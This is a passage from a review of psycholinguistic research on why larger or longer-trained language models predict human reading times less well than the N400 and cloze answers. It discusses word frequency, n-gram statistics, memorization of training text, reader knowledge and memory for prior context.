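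A test on another model extends the result to much longer training. SmolLM2-360M's score on the tests of linguistic rules was 0.81 at its first available checkpoint, after 250 billion tokens, and hardly changed afterwards. Between then and 4 trillion tokens, more than 13 times as many as Pythia was trained on, its average brain score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. Its scores for world knowledge and reasoning rose modestly, from 0.52 to 0.57. The extra training therefore had little effect on how well this model fit brain activity.

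### The N400

The N400 can be compared more directly with reading times, because researchers usually predict it from surprisal. *So Cloze yet So Far* (2021) reported that a model's surprisal predicts the size of the N400 better than cloze probability does. It also described earlier studies in which better language models fit the N400 more closely. Those studies predate most of the evidence that stronger models predict reading times less well, so the N400 might still have shown the same reversal.

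So far, brain recordings have not shown the same divergence. In *Revenge of the Fallen?*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested 14 models with about 130 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same English text. Larger models fit better on four of six N400 datasets. Five of the models were Pythia Transformers, and the rest were RWKV and Mamba models, which are newer recurrent networks of the same broad type as LSTMs. At most sizes, the recurrent models fit the N400 better than Pythia did, so a model's design matters as well as its size.

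Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, then compared Pythia models at different stages of training with data from nine N400 studies and four reading-time datasets. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As in Oh and Schuler's work, the fit to reading times improved over the first 2 billion tokens. After that, longer training and larger size each made the fit worse (p = 0.03 for both).

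The same checkpoints of the same models showed nearly the reverse pattern for the N400. The fit was poor and did not change during the first 2 billion tokens of training. After that, it improved with model size (p < 0.0001) and with further training (p = 0.0001), and larger models gained more from further training.

Michaelov and Bergen looked for an explanation in what the models learned during training. Over the first 2 billion tokens, the models improved most at simple next-word prediction. Later, they got better at producing text that makes sense as a whole. The researchers suggest that reading times depend more on surface statistics, such as which words tend to follow each other, while the N400 depends more on meaning. They presented these results as a conference poster in October 2026.

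### People's guesses

Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with people's guesses, and the simplest comparison is of accuracy. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of web text. People did worse than even relatively small language models. However, consciously guessing the next token is unfamiliar to people, while models are trained almost entirely on this task. People's fast, automatic expectations during reading could be more accurate than their deliberate guesses.

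Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that larger models are better at reproducing people's responses to sentence openings, so greater accuracy does not necessarily make models less like people. They compared Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with human responses to 3,085 English sentence openings, most of them seven to ten words long. Each opening had at least 100 responses.

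One opening was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People's five most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". A Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest, but its top five also included "new" and "pest". The 2.8-billion-parameter model replaced these with "colony" and a token that is probably the beginning of "wasp".

Across all the sentences, larger models generally ranked the human answers more like people did. The closest match, a correlation of about 0.49, came from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on text with duplicates removed. As training continued, the match improved more and more slowly, then declined slightly at the end.

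Even this model gave people's most common answers too little probability. Answers that three-quarters of people gave received a probability of only about 0.25 on average. That is a surprisal of 2.0 bits, while the cloze probability implies 0.4 bits. The shortfall may be even larger, because Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first token of each answer, and a whole word can't be more probable than its first token. In 2024, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang had also found, in several other models, that large models trained for longer estimated the probability of people's answers better but still underestimated it.

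Part of the shortfall may come from the task. Suppose everyone considers one word 60 per cent likely and another 40 per cent likely. If they all answer with the likelier word, its cloze probability is 100 per cent, and a model with the same expectations would appear to underestimate it. Jacobs and Grobol also suggest that people may not choose words in proportion to how strongly each comes to mind. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people's guesses for Smith and Levy's four-word openings were spread more evenly than the continuations in web text.

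Jacobs and Grobol also report that larger models match people's answers only slightly better in meaning. For each answer word, they listed the 20 words closest to it in meaning among people's answers and the 20 closest among a model's, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The average overlap was 48.7 per cent for a model with 70 million parameters and 49.8 per cent for one with 2.8 billion. With shorter lists, size made no significant difference. Larger models generally did better in a separate analysis based on which words appeared as answers to the same openings. The clearest benefit of size is therefore in ranking the words that people give.

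Jacobs and Grobol's comparison with n-gram statistics may help explain why larger models fit cloze answers better but reading times worse. The correlation between the models' predictions and counts of sequences of up to five words fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the largest. People's answers correlated with the same counts at only 0.18. As models grow, they rely less on short word sequences, which brings them closer to people's considered guesses. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that reading depends more on such local statistics than guessing does, so the same change would worsen the fit to reading times.

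### Which measures diverge

| Human measure | What researchers take from the model | Trend in larger or longer-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading times, mostly English | surprisal | fit falls after an early peak |
| fMRI | surprisal | fit falls with size |
| fMRI and electrocorticography | internal vectors | fit rises, levels off or falls, depending on the control |
| N400 | surprisal | fit rises |
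| Cloze answers | probability of each answer | ranking improves, but favourite answers get too little probability |

The distinction between surface statistics and meaning accounts for reading times, the N400 and cloze answers, but it fits the fMRI results less well. The language network responds to the meaning of sentences as well as to their words, so if larger models captured meaning better, their surprisals should also have predicted the network's activity better.

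The type of text may also matter. The N400 and cloze results come from isolated sentences, many of which psychologists wrote to make a particular word more or less predictable. The reading-time and fMRI declines come mostly from continuous stories and articles, and the 78 people in the scanner heard the same stories that produced a decline in self-paced reading. Continuous text gives a strong model more context, names and facts to use than a ten-word sentence does. Existing studies therefore can't fully separate the effect of the human measure from the effect of the text. Repeating the cloze comparison on the Provo Corpus could separate the two, because researchers have collected both eye movements and about 40 guesses for every word in its 55 short English passages.

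## Do larger models predict rare words too well?

As language models get larger, their probabilities match human reading times less closely, mostly on rare words and especially on names, nouns and adjectives. People slow down on these words, but large models often give the same words a high probability. Researchers disagree about the reason. Some argue that large models predict rare words more accurately than readers can. Others argue that reading times follow the statistics of short word sequences, while large models use much more information.

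### The words with the largest errors

Oh and Schuler, who found the decline in 17 models, also looked for the words responsible for it. They calculated each regression's error on a word by subtracting the predicted reading time from the actual time. They labelled every word by its part of speech, its place in the structure of the sentence, and whether it belonged to a name. For each group of words, they measured how steeply the squared errors rose as the language models' perplexity fell. They set aside the group with the steepest rise and repeated the search on the remaining words.

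Names ranked in the top two groups for every combination of model family and dataset, and other nouns and adjectives also ranked high. The regressions predicted reading times that were too short for these words, and the shortfall grew with model size. Average surprisal on these groups typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models in a family, a bigger gap than on the text as a whole.

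A language model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis". But according to earlier studies that Oh and Schuler cite, people take longer over a famous name than over a phrase like "a singer" because the name brings many associations to mind. If so, part of the slowdown on names is unrelated to how unexpected they are, and even a perfect measure of reader expectation would not account for it.

Groups defined by sentence structure turned up less often. They included words at the ends of embedded clauses and words that complete a link to something much earlier in the sentence. Many of these words were nouns or adjectives, so part of speech seems to matter more than position.

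For some function words, the regressions made the opposite error. They predicted reading times that were too long for modal verbs such as "could" in the Natural Stories Corpus and for conjunctions in the Dundee Corpus, and larger models made this worse. However, the smallest and largest models differed by less than 1 bit in surprisal on the modals, and Oh and Schuler traced the error to the regression.

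### How errors on names spread to function words

Suppose people slow down by 30 milliseconds on a name and by 6 on a function word. A small model assigns 10 bits of surprisal to the name and 2 to the function word, so a slope of 3 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A large model predicts the name much better and assigns it only 4 bits, but still assigns 2 to the function word.

No single slope now fits both words. If the line must pass through zero, the slope with the smallest total squared error is

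(4 × 30 + 2 × 6) / (4² + 2²) = 132 / 20 = 6.6 milliseconds per bit.

| | Name | Function word |
|---|---|---|
| Actual slowdown | 30 ms | 6 ms |
| Small model's surprisal | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Prediction at 3 ms per bit | 30 ms | 6 ms |
| Large model's surprisal | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Prediction at 6.6 ms per bit | 26.4 ms | 13.2 ms |

At the old slope, the large model's surprisal would have predicted only 12 milliseconds for the name, which is 18 too few. The steeper slope reduces the shortfall to 3.6 milliseconds but more than doubles the prediction for the function word. Both models assign the function word the same surprisal, so its predicted time gets worse only because the regression steepens the slope to fit the name.

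A real regression has thousands of words, an intercept and other predictors, so the distortion is less extreme than in this example. But the example shows why overpredicted function words are not evidence that large models assign those words the wrong probabilities.

### The frequency account

Names, nouns and adjectives are mostly rarer than modals and conjunctions, so word frequency could explain both errors. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) tested this with four model families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia. They used the Natural Stories and Dundee data and added eye-tracking records from the Provo Corpus and from GECO, in which 14 people read Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. Their baseline included word frequency, estimated from about 33 billion tokens of text.

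Across all four datasets, errors generally grew as models got larger. Oh and colleagues then divided the words into fifths by frequency. On every dataset, the trend was significantly steeper for the rarest fifth than for the others. Surprisals also differed most between model sizes on these words, with larger models giving them much lower values. The regressions mainly predicted reading times that were too short for the rarest words and, as in the invented example, too long for more common ones.

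Checkpoints of the Pythia models show how this pattern develops. Over the first 256 training steps, models of every size mainly learned to predict frequent tokens. They then began to learn rarer ones, and up to step 1,000 their surprisals were not strongly related to their size. From step 2,000, larger models gave lower surprisals than smaller ones, and by the end of training the gap was widest on the rarest words.

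Up to step 1,000, or about two billion tokens, learning to predict rare words reduced the models' errors in predicting reading times. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting rare words, but their reading-time errors grew again, fastest for the largest models. This explains why the fit to reading times peaks during training and why model size matters only after the peak.

Oh and colleagues also asked how large models predict these words. They gave the fully trained Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each word in the rarest fifth. Surprisals rose as the context shrank, and they rose more for larger models, which therefore rely more on distant text. But the larger models predicted the words better even with nine tokens, so they must also have learned stronger associations between nearby words. The test compared only the models' surprisals, so it does not show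 which of these advantages harms the fit to reading times. It also does not show how much factual knowledge from the training text contributes.

In a 2025 conference abstract, *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount*, Oh and Schuler tested two predictions they derived from the frequency account. Model size and training should affect a regression's errors most on the rarest words, and adding word frequency to the regression should help more when the surprisals come from larger, longer-trained models. They tested four Pythia models at five points in training on ten measures of English reading, and calculated the errors on held-out data. The results supported both predictions (p < 0.001).

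### Does a rare word cost time even when readers expect it?

These findings may mean that large models misjudge how strongly readers expect rare words. Alternatively, rare words may take longer to read no matter how strongly readers expect them, and a weaker model's surprisals may fit reading times better because they reflect word frequency as well as expectation. In that case, a large model could estimate readers' expectations accurately and still predict their reading times less well.

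Shain (2024), in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, compares the sentences "She purchased a beer" and "She purchased a cauldron". "Cauldron" seems harder to read, but it is both rarer and less predictable here, so either property could explain the difficulty. To separate the two, Shain used the same six English datasets as the large study of the logarithmic relationship, with surprisals from the smallest GPT-2 model and word frequencies from a 6.5-billion-word reconstruction of that model's training text. Frequency and surprisal each helped predict new reading times. Their effects mostly added together, with little sign that rarity matters less for a predictable word.

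A reader may need more time to retrieve a rare word from memory, whatever the context. Or readers may forget earlier words and rely partly on how common a word is in general. Shain notes that only the forgetting explanation predicts further effects of how common word pairs and triples are, because a reader who remembers just the last word or two should rely on those. The data gave some support to this prediction. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, had also found that local word statistics affect reading times beyond surprisal computed from the full context.

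A separate effect of rarity on reading time can't easily explain the whole decline, because Oh and colleagues found the decline even when their baseline included word frequency. However, their baseline assumed a linear relationship between log reading time and log frequency. If the rarest words slow readers more than this relationship predicts, a weak model's high surprisals could still account for the extra slowdown.

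Frequency may matter more than context. In *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024) removed the part of their context measure that overlaps with word frequency. The remainder explained much less of the variation in reading times, and they concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the role of context.

One weakness of such comparisons is that surprisal usually comes from a language model and frequency from a separate word count. In *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) instead derived both from mGPT, a multilingual model. They had the model generate text and used its probabilities to estimate how often it would produce each word. Across eleven languages, frequency still predicted first-pass reading times better than surprisal did.

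The source of the frequencies nevertheless affects the results. After "The soup was seasoned with", "salt" is much more probable than "coriander". But "salt" is also much more common, so researchers measure how much the context helped by subtracting each word's surprisal in context from its surprisal based on frequency alone. With frequencies from a standard word list, the context helps both words about equally, by 11.7 for "salt" and 11.5 for "coriander" on a logarithmic scale. With frequencies from mGPT itself, it helps "coriander" much more, by 22.9 compared with 16.7 for "salt". Across the eleven languages, this measure predicted reading times better when the frequencies came from the model. mGPT's estimates are imperfect too, because the text it generates contains disproportionate amounts of Hebrew, Greek and Russian.

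### The n-gram account

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mainly follow low-order n-gram statistics, meaning how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. If so, a language model fits reading times best when its predictions most resemble these statistics, and the fit declines as the model learns to use richer context.

They base the proposal partly on the timing of eye movements. The N400, which many researchers interpret as the brain activating a word's meaning, occurs about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the eyes reach the word. The processes that researchers associate with fitting the word into the sentence come later still. But readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the brain must start preparing each eye movement at least 110 milliseconds in advance.

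Suppose a reader spends 250 milliseconds on one word, 40 moving to the next and 250 on that one. The reader must start preparing to leave the second word by about 430 milliseconds after reaching the first (Michaelov and Levy give 450), when the brain is still activating the first word's meaning. So the time spent on the second word can hardly depend on a full interpretation of everything before it. A prediction based on word pairs only requires recognizing the previous word, which can happen sooner.

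This argument applies only to how readers use the most recent word. Readers have had time to interpret the text before it, and Michaelov and Levy accept that this earlier text may influence reading. The calculation also concerns eye movements, but the decline appears in self-paced reading too, which records key presses.

In their first experiment, Michaelov and Levy counted word sequences in six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. They compared the resulting surprisals with average reading times for 2,449 words of the Provo Corpus. Surprisals based on single words and pairs correlated best with reading times, and each increase in length from three to five words lowered the correlation. Larger collections also tended to lower the correlation for these longer sequences, but raised it very slightly for single words and pairs. Inverse scaling thus appeared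 even without a neural network, but only for the longer sequences.

Goodkind and Bicknell's 2018 study had found the opposite for sequence length. Their model based on word pairs fit reading times worst, and the fit improved with longer sequences. Michaelov and Levy note that the earlier studies used only about a billion tokens of text, too little for the decline to appear. Another difference is that Goodkind and Bicknell measured how much surprisal added to a baseline regression, while Michaelov and Levy used simple correlations. Common words are usually short, and people read short words quickly, so what looks like an effect of frequency in a simple correlation may be an effect of length.

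In their second experiment, Michaelov and Levy followed ten Pythia models through training. At each checkpoint, they calculated how closely the model's surprisals correlated with n-gram surprisals and with reading times. The two correlations rose and fell together. For first-pass durations, the correlation between them was 0.99 when the n-grams were word pairs and 0.74 when they were single words.

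A third experiment added the English GECO data and two more groups of models. Across every group, dataset and reading measure, the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 for pairs and triples, and from 0.24 to 0.99 for single words. Word frequency alone therefore tracks the rise and fall less reliably than short sequences do.

But n-gram statistics are only part of the explanation. At their best, the neural models correlated slightly more closely with reading times than the n-gram counts did. They may handle rare sequences better, or they may capture something else that affects eye movements, such as similarity in meaning between words.

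*From Exposure to Expectation* also suggests that readers use longer context. This 2026 study compared mGPT's surprisals with the total time that Chilean readers spent on each word of Spanish texts. The effect of surprisal shrank each time the researchers cut the model's context, though it remained even with three words. If readers used only the last two or three words, the longer context should not have strengthened the effect.

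### The Chinese test

Zhu and colleagues tested the n-gram account on their five Chinese models, using word-sequence statistics from Chinese Wikipedia. The results for news reports supported the account. Across 200 checkpoints, the more closely the models' surprisals resembled the statistics for word pairs and triples, the more closely they correlated with reading times (r = 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the measure). The results for encyclopedia passages were similar, except for first fixations.

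On the novel, models that resembled n-gram statistics less tended to correlate better with reading times on every reading measure. Zhu and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of only the checkpoints from each model's best fit onwards, where the n-gram account predicts that similarity and fit should decline together. The two did decline together for every model and measure on the news reports and encyclopedia passages. On the novel, the correlation between them was negative in eight cases and positive in seven.

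The contrast is clearest in the largest model. The table shows how far its correlation with trigram surprisal fell and what share of its peak gain in fit it had lost by the end of training.

| Reading data | Drop in similarity to trigrams | Loss of fit, first fixation | Loss of fit, total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.19 | 1% | 3% |
| News reports | 0.19 | 41% | 24% |
| Encyclopedia passages | 0.32 | 76% | 85% |

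For the same drop in similarity, the fit worsened greatly on the news reports but hardly at all on the novel. Moving away from n-gram statistics is therefore not enough to worsen the fit.

Wikipedia may be a poor source of statistics for fiction, and its trigrams did predict the novel less well than they predicted the other texts. Trigram surprisal also did not correlate with first fixations on the novel. But its correlation with total reading time was similar on all three texts (0.39 to 0.47), so these problems can't account for the whole difference.

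The novel's genre alone can't explain the exception either. The Chinese readers read a translation of *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, the same book that the English GECO readers read. On the English text, larger models fit reading times worse, and similarity to n-grams tracked how well surprisal correlated with reading times. Something besides the story must therefore contribute, such as the language, the readers or the models. The Chinese models' shorter training is an unlikely cause. They were trained on 30 billion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, but Oh and colleagues report that Pythia's fit changed relatively little after step 8,000, or about 17 billion tokens.

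### Where the two accounts disagree

On both accounts, a large model uses information that does not shape human reading times. According to the frequency account, the model matches reading times less well because it predicts rare words too accurately, whether the clues are near or far. According to the n-gram account, the cause is its use of clues beyond the neighbouring words, whether the predicted word is rare or common.

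The n-gram and frequency accounts differ on "Presley", a rare word that often follows "Elvis" in text. If the n-gram account is right, readers should strongly expect "Presley" after "Elvis", and a large model's low surprisal should match their reading times. If the frequency account is right, predictions like this one make large models fit reading times badly. The large errors on names seem to favour the frequency account, but Oh and Schuler did not separate the first word of a name from the words that follow it.

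The order in which models learn gives some support to the n-gram account. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compares Pythia's surprisals with word frequency and with people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. In the smallest model tested, with 70 million parameters, surprisals matched word frequency most closely after 128 training steps, or about 268 million tokens. The fit to reading times peaks much later, at about two billion tokens. Michaelov and Levy note that similarity to word pairs and triples peaks around the same time as this fit.

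This weakens Oh and colleagues' suggestion that less-trained models fit better because their surprisals implicitly capture word frequency. It does not refute their main claim, which requires only that models eventually predict rare words too well.

Each team's main result would also follow from the other team's explanation. Based on frequency alone, a word that occurs once per million words has a surprisal of about 20 bits, while one that occurs once per 20 words has about 4.3, so context can reduce the rare word's surprisal much further. As a model moves from n-gram statistics to richer context, its predictions should therefore change most on rare words, even if rarity itself is not the problem. And if a model learns to predict rare words from distant clues, its predictions will become less similar to n-gram statistics, even if readers don't rely on n-grams.

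Correlations across checkpoints can't resolve this. Successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, and, as with the brain scores, any other model property that peaked near step 1,000 would correlate with the fit about as well.

A more direct test would use rare and common words, with some of each predictable from the word just before and others only from earlier text. If the n-gram account is right, large models should underestimate reading times mainly for words that depend on earlier text. If the frequency account is right, they should do so mainly for rare words, including those that the previous word makes likely.

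## Does memorization of training text explain the gap?

Large language models give high probabilities to names and other rare words that slow readers down. One possible reason is that they have memorized their training text, which could mean three things. The training text may have included the passages that people read in the experiments, a problem known as data leakage. A model may be able to reproduce long stretches of its training text word for word. Or it may retain facts and phrases that most readers never learned or have forgotten. Leakage does not explain the decline in fit, and a model's fit can decline without it reproducing any text. Retained facts and phrases are a more plausible cause, but the evidence for this is indirect.

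### Did the training text include the test passages?

Most of the passages in the English reading datasets are available online, where developers collect training text. A model trained on a passage may give its words artificially low surprisals. If larger models memorize more of these passages, memorization alone could make their surprisals fit reading times worse. Wilcox and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023.

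Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, compared five English datasets (Natural Stories, Dundee, Provo, GECO and 13 passages from the Brown Corpus) with Pythia's training text and with OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text with about 8.7 billion tokens. For each passage, they found the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training text and counted how often it occurs there.

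Only Provo has passages that appear in full in the training data. Most of the Provo passages with high overlap occur fewer than ten times in either training dataset. In the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, the other overlaps of more than 100 tokens occur at most twice.

Even a few copies of the test passages might matter, so the researchers also trained models on text without them. They divided Pythia's training text into 143 blocks of about 2.1 billion tokens each. In 18 of these blocks, no run of more than 11 tokens matched any test passage. They trained three models, with 28 million, 70 million and 162 million parameters, on ten of the 18 blocks, or about 20.9 billion tokens. On all five datasets, the larger models still fit reading times worse.

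The researchers then introduced leakage on purpose by training the same three models further on the test passages, for five or ten steps that each covered all the passages about once. Perplexity and fit both fell more for the larger models. Leakage would therefore exaggerate inverse scaling, but inverse scaling also occurs without it. Oh and colleagues expect this test to overstate the effect of ordinary leakage, because the models had processed the passages repeatedly and just before the measurement.

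The three models are small. The search detected only exact matches, so it could have missed a lightly edited copy of a passage. The filter also left most facts in place. A model can learn Elvis Presley's birthplace from thousands of web pages that share no long phrase with a test passage.

### Reproducing text word for word

Carlini and colleagues published the first paper on extracting training text from large language models in 2021. In the test that became standard, researchers give a model the opening of a passage from its training text and have it continue with its most probable token at each step. The extraction succeeds if the continuation matches the original exactly. Larger models generally reproduce more text, and longer openings increase the amount.

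A model can reproduce text exactly without having memorized it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training text is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. Given 50 tokens of context, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.5 per cent of the training passages and 1.8 per cent of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, it matched 0.74 per cent of the training passages and only one new passage, whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

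These averages conceal large differences between books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of the passages they sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but it had memorized almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

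The same study included Pythia-12B, the largest model whose fit to reading times Oh and Schuler had tracked through training. The researchers calculated how much of *Harry Potter* lies in 50-token passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries when given the preceding 50 tokens. The share was 91 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B but 0.4 per cent for Pythia-12B, although both were trained on Books3. Pythia-12B's fit to reading times had still clearly declined during training, so a model can diverge from readers while reproducing very little text.

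A language model can fit reading times poorly on a passage it has almost no chance of reproducing. Exact reproduction requires a high probability for every token, but errors on a few words can worsen the fit to reading times. To reproduce a 50-token passage at least once in 1,000 tries, a model must give it a total surprisal of no more than about 10 bits, or 0.2 bits per token. Suppose a small model averages 4 bits per token, for a total of 200 bits. A larger model gives five rare words 4 bits each instead of 10, which lowers the total to 170. Its chance of reproducing the passage is still only about 1 in 10⁵¹, but at 3 milliseconds per bit, its predicted reading time for each rare word is 18 milliseconds shorter.

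Memorization can also lower surprisal on text that a model will almost never reproduce. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a book by the same author published after the period that data covers. They counted a stretch of 50 tokens as memorized if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any stretch of the new book, excluding the new book's quotations from older sources. On this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book could realistically be extracted word for word within 100,000 tries.

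Asking very large models to complete the test passages, as Oh, Zhu and Schuler suggest, is one way to check for leakage, but it would miss most of the memorized text in a book like *The Da Vinci Code*. GECO, one of the standard reading datasets, uses a 1920 novel that is free to download, so a newer model could have memorized much of it without being able to recite it.

### Facts and phrases that readers lack

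Oh and Linzen argue that large models diverge from readers partly because the models retain far more information. Their main example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Readers who know this fact can predict "Tupelo", but many readers never learned it or have forgotten it.

Suppose an informed reader gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2 and an uninformed reader gives it 1/1,024. Their surprisals are 1 bit and 10 bits. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, the uninformed reader should take 18 to 36 milliseconds longer to read the word. A large model that has learned the fact gives a surprisal close to the informed reader's, so it will underestimate how long uninformed readers take.

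Oh and Linzen give three reasons why models acquire so much knowledge. First, the models' training text includes a great deal of factual material, such as Wikipedia. Second, it contains vastly more text than any person could read. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion words, about 150,000 times as many as a child experiences by the age of 12. Third, models do not easily forget what they have learned, sometimes from only a handful of exposures, while people do.

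The argument applies to idioms and famous documents as well as facts. A model can learn many more idioms like "spill the beans" than any one reader, including idioms from dialects the reader doesn't know. It may also have memorized famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which few people know by heart.

The way models learn may widen the gap. Training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the word that comes next, which favours "Tupelo" over every other city as Presley's birthplace. But a reader who doesn't know where he was born can still expect a city, and may find a plausible wrong answer fairly predictable. Oh and Linzen suspect that models spread their probability over such alternatives less than people do.

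Memorization is consistent with the large errors on names and with the Pythia models' world knowledge, which kept improving after their fit to reading times had peaked. But the frequency and n-gram accounts predict much the same pattern. Michaelov and Levy also point out that models might diverge from people even if both learned from exactly the same text, so the gap may not require excess knowledge.

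### Expert readers

If readers' knowledge matters, a model should predict their reading times better when its knowledge resembles theirs. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, tested this with 75 German university students, 43 in biology and 32 in physics. Each student read six biology and six physics passages from textbooks with a camera tracking their eyes. Students read faster in their own field, spending 11 milliseconds less on each word in the first pass and 81 milliseconds less in total.

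The researchers started with a German model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They trained one copy further on biology articles and another on physics articles, all from Wikipedia and a popular science website. They then compared three ways of predicting the reading times. The first used the original model for everyone, and the second used the model that matched the subject of the text. The third used the model that matched the reader, so a biology student's surprisals came from the biology model even for a physics text.

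| Source of surprisal | Gain, first-pass duration | Gain, go-past duration | Gain, total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 110.6 | 141.3 |
| Model matched to the text | 83.6 | 114.5 | 145.4 |
| Model matched to the reader | 85.8 | 154.6 | 175.8 |

Models matched to the reader fit go-past duration and total reading time significantly better than models matched to the text. A model that predicts a biology text well is therefore not the best predictor of how a physics student will read it. For first-pass duration, the two kinds of matching did not differ significantly.

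More specialist training did not always improve the fit. When the researchers updated all of a model's weights, the fit to the two later measures peaked after about 1,024 training steps and had declined by step 16,384. The physics model tended to peak earlier than the biology model. Perplexity on text from the model's own field kept falling. Most of this drop came from technical terms, while the surprisal of common words hardly changed.

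The researchers also tried adapters, small added layers that learn the new material while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters learn more slowly, and the fit to the later measures peaked at around 4,096 steps. The fit for biology might have improved further with training beyond step 16,384.

Oh and Linzen interpret the decline as a sign that the models had acquired more factual expertise than the students. Škrjanec and Demberg instead suggest that the models had become too closely tuned to the specialist articles and were losing what they had learned about ordinary German. Their evidence is that the models' perplexity on general text had begun to rise.

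The small amount of specialist text also makes superhuman expertise a less certain explanation. The biology collection has about 10.6 million words, roughly a tenth of what Oh and Linzen estimate a child experiences by age 12. A model could still retain more of those words than a student would. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the fit worsens mainly on technical terms from the reader's own field or on other words as well.

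The results for first-pass duration are harder for the knowledge account to explain. Matching the model to the reader did not clearly affect this measure, yet Oh, Zhu and Schuler found inverse scaling in first-pass durations on three English datasets. If a reader's knowledge mainly affects rereading, a model's excess knowledge can't easily explain a decline in fit that appears before any rereading. However, biology and physics students share much scientific vocabulary, so a comparison with complete novices might reveal a larger early effect.

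### Measuring what each reader knows

Oh and Linzen themselves call the existing evidence "observational and preliminary". Most of it comes from newspaper articles and stories rather than texts designed to vary what readers know. Oh and Linzen propose recording reading times for sentences that state facts about real people and places, then using a questionnaire to find out which of those facts each reader knew. Researchers could do the same with idioms and famous documents.

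Such an experiment could distinguish between the competing explanations. If the problem is that a large model knows more than readers do, it should predict reading times well for people who know that Presley was born in Tupelo and underestimate them for people who don't. If rare words take longer to read no matter how strongly readers expect them, the model should underestimate reading times for both groups.

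Research on brain responses offers a close precedent. *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials* (Troyer, 2026) describes an earlier study in which students read statements about the world of Harry Potter, such as "Harry has a Patronus. It takes the form of a stag." Other versions ended with a wrong but plausible word, such as "lion". Wrong endings produced a larger N400 than correct ones, and the difference grew with students' scores on a trivia quiz. The least knowledgeable students showed no observable difference. Later studies also recorded whether each participant knew each fact, which is close to what Oh and Linzen propose.

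These studies show that knowledge can affect a reader's response within half a second, but they don't show that it explains the decline in fit to reading times. Larger models fit the N400 better, even though the N400 is sensitive to what a person knows. That may be because most of the sentences in those comparisons require little specialized knowledge. Researchers could test this by comparing small and large models on the Harry Potter sentences, separately for fans and for people who barely know the books.

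Troyer's new analysis also suggests that researchers should test readers' knowledge directly instead of estimating it from how much they have read. In one set of sentences, the wizards' bank was run by "goblins" (correct), "werewolves" (wrong but related) or "Alohomora" (an unrelated word, the name of a spell). The N400 was smaller for related wrong words than for unrelated ones. How often participants had watched the films explained this difference better than how often they had read the books.

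## Do models remember the preceding text better than readers do?

Language models keep a far more exact record of the preceding text than readers do. When a passage repeats, a model predicts it almost perfectly the second time, while people still make many mistakes. It is less clear whether this explains why larger models fit reading times worse. Cutting off the context of large models improved their fit, but attempts to build forgetting into small models have had conflicting results.

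### How attention reaches earlier words

Each layer of a Transformer updates the current token's vector with information from earlier tokens, using a procedure called attention. The layer scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Most models run several separate versions of this procedure, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer.

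This calculation does not automatically give earlier tokens less weight. A model can learn to favour nearby words, but a word 900 tokens back can still receive as much weight as the previous one. Every token in the context window stays available exactly as the network stored it. The window holds 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 and up to millions in newer models.

Readers soon forget the exact wording of a text and remember mainly its meaning. Oh and Linzen give the example of a 19th-century Russian novel with a large cast. A name that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and a model can retrieve it from many pages back when a reader can't.

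### Guessing repeated text

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) compared people's next-word guesses with those of the smallest GPT-2 model. They took five passages of about 50 to 110 words from transcripts of spoken stories and presented each two to four times in a row. The 100 participants saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one.

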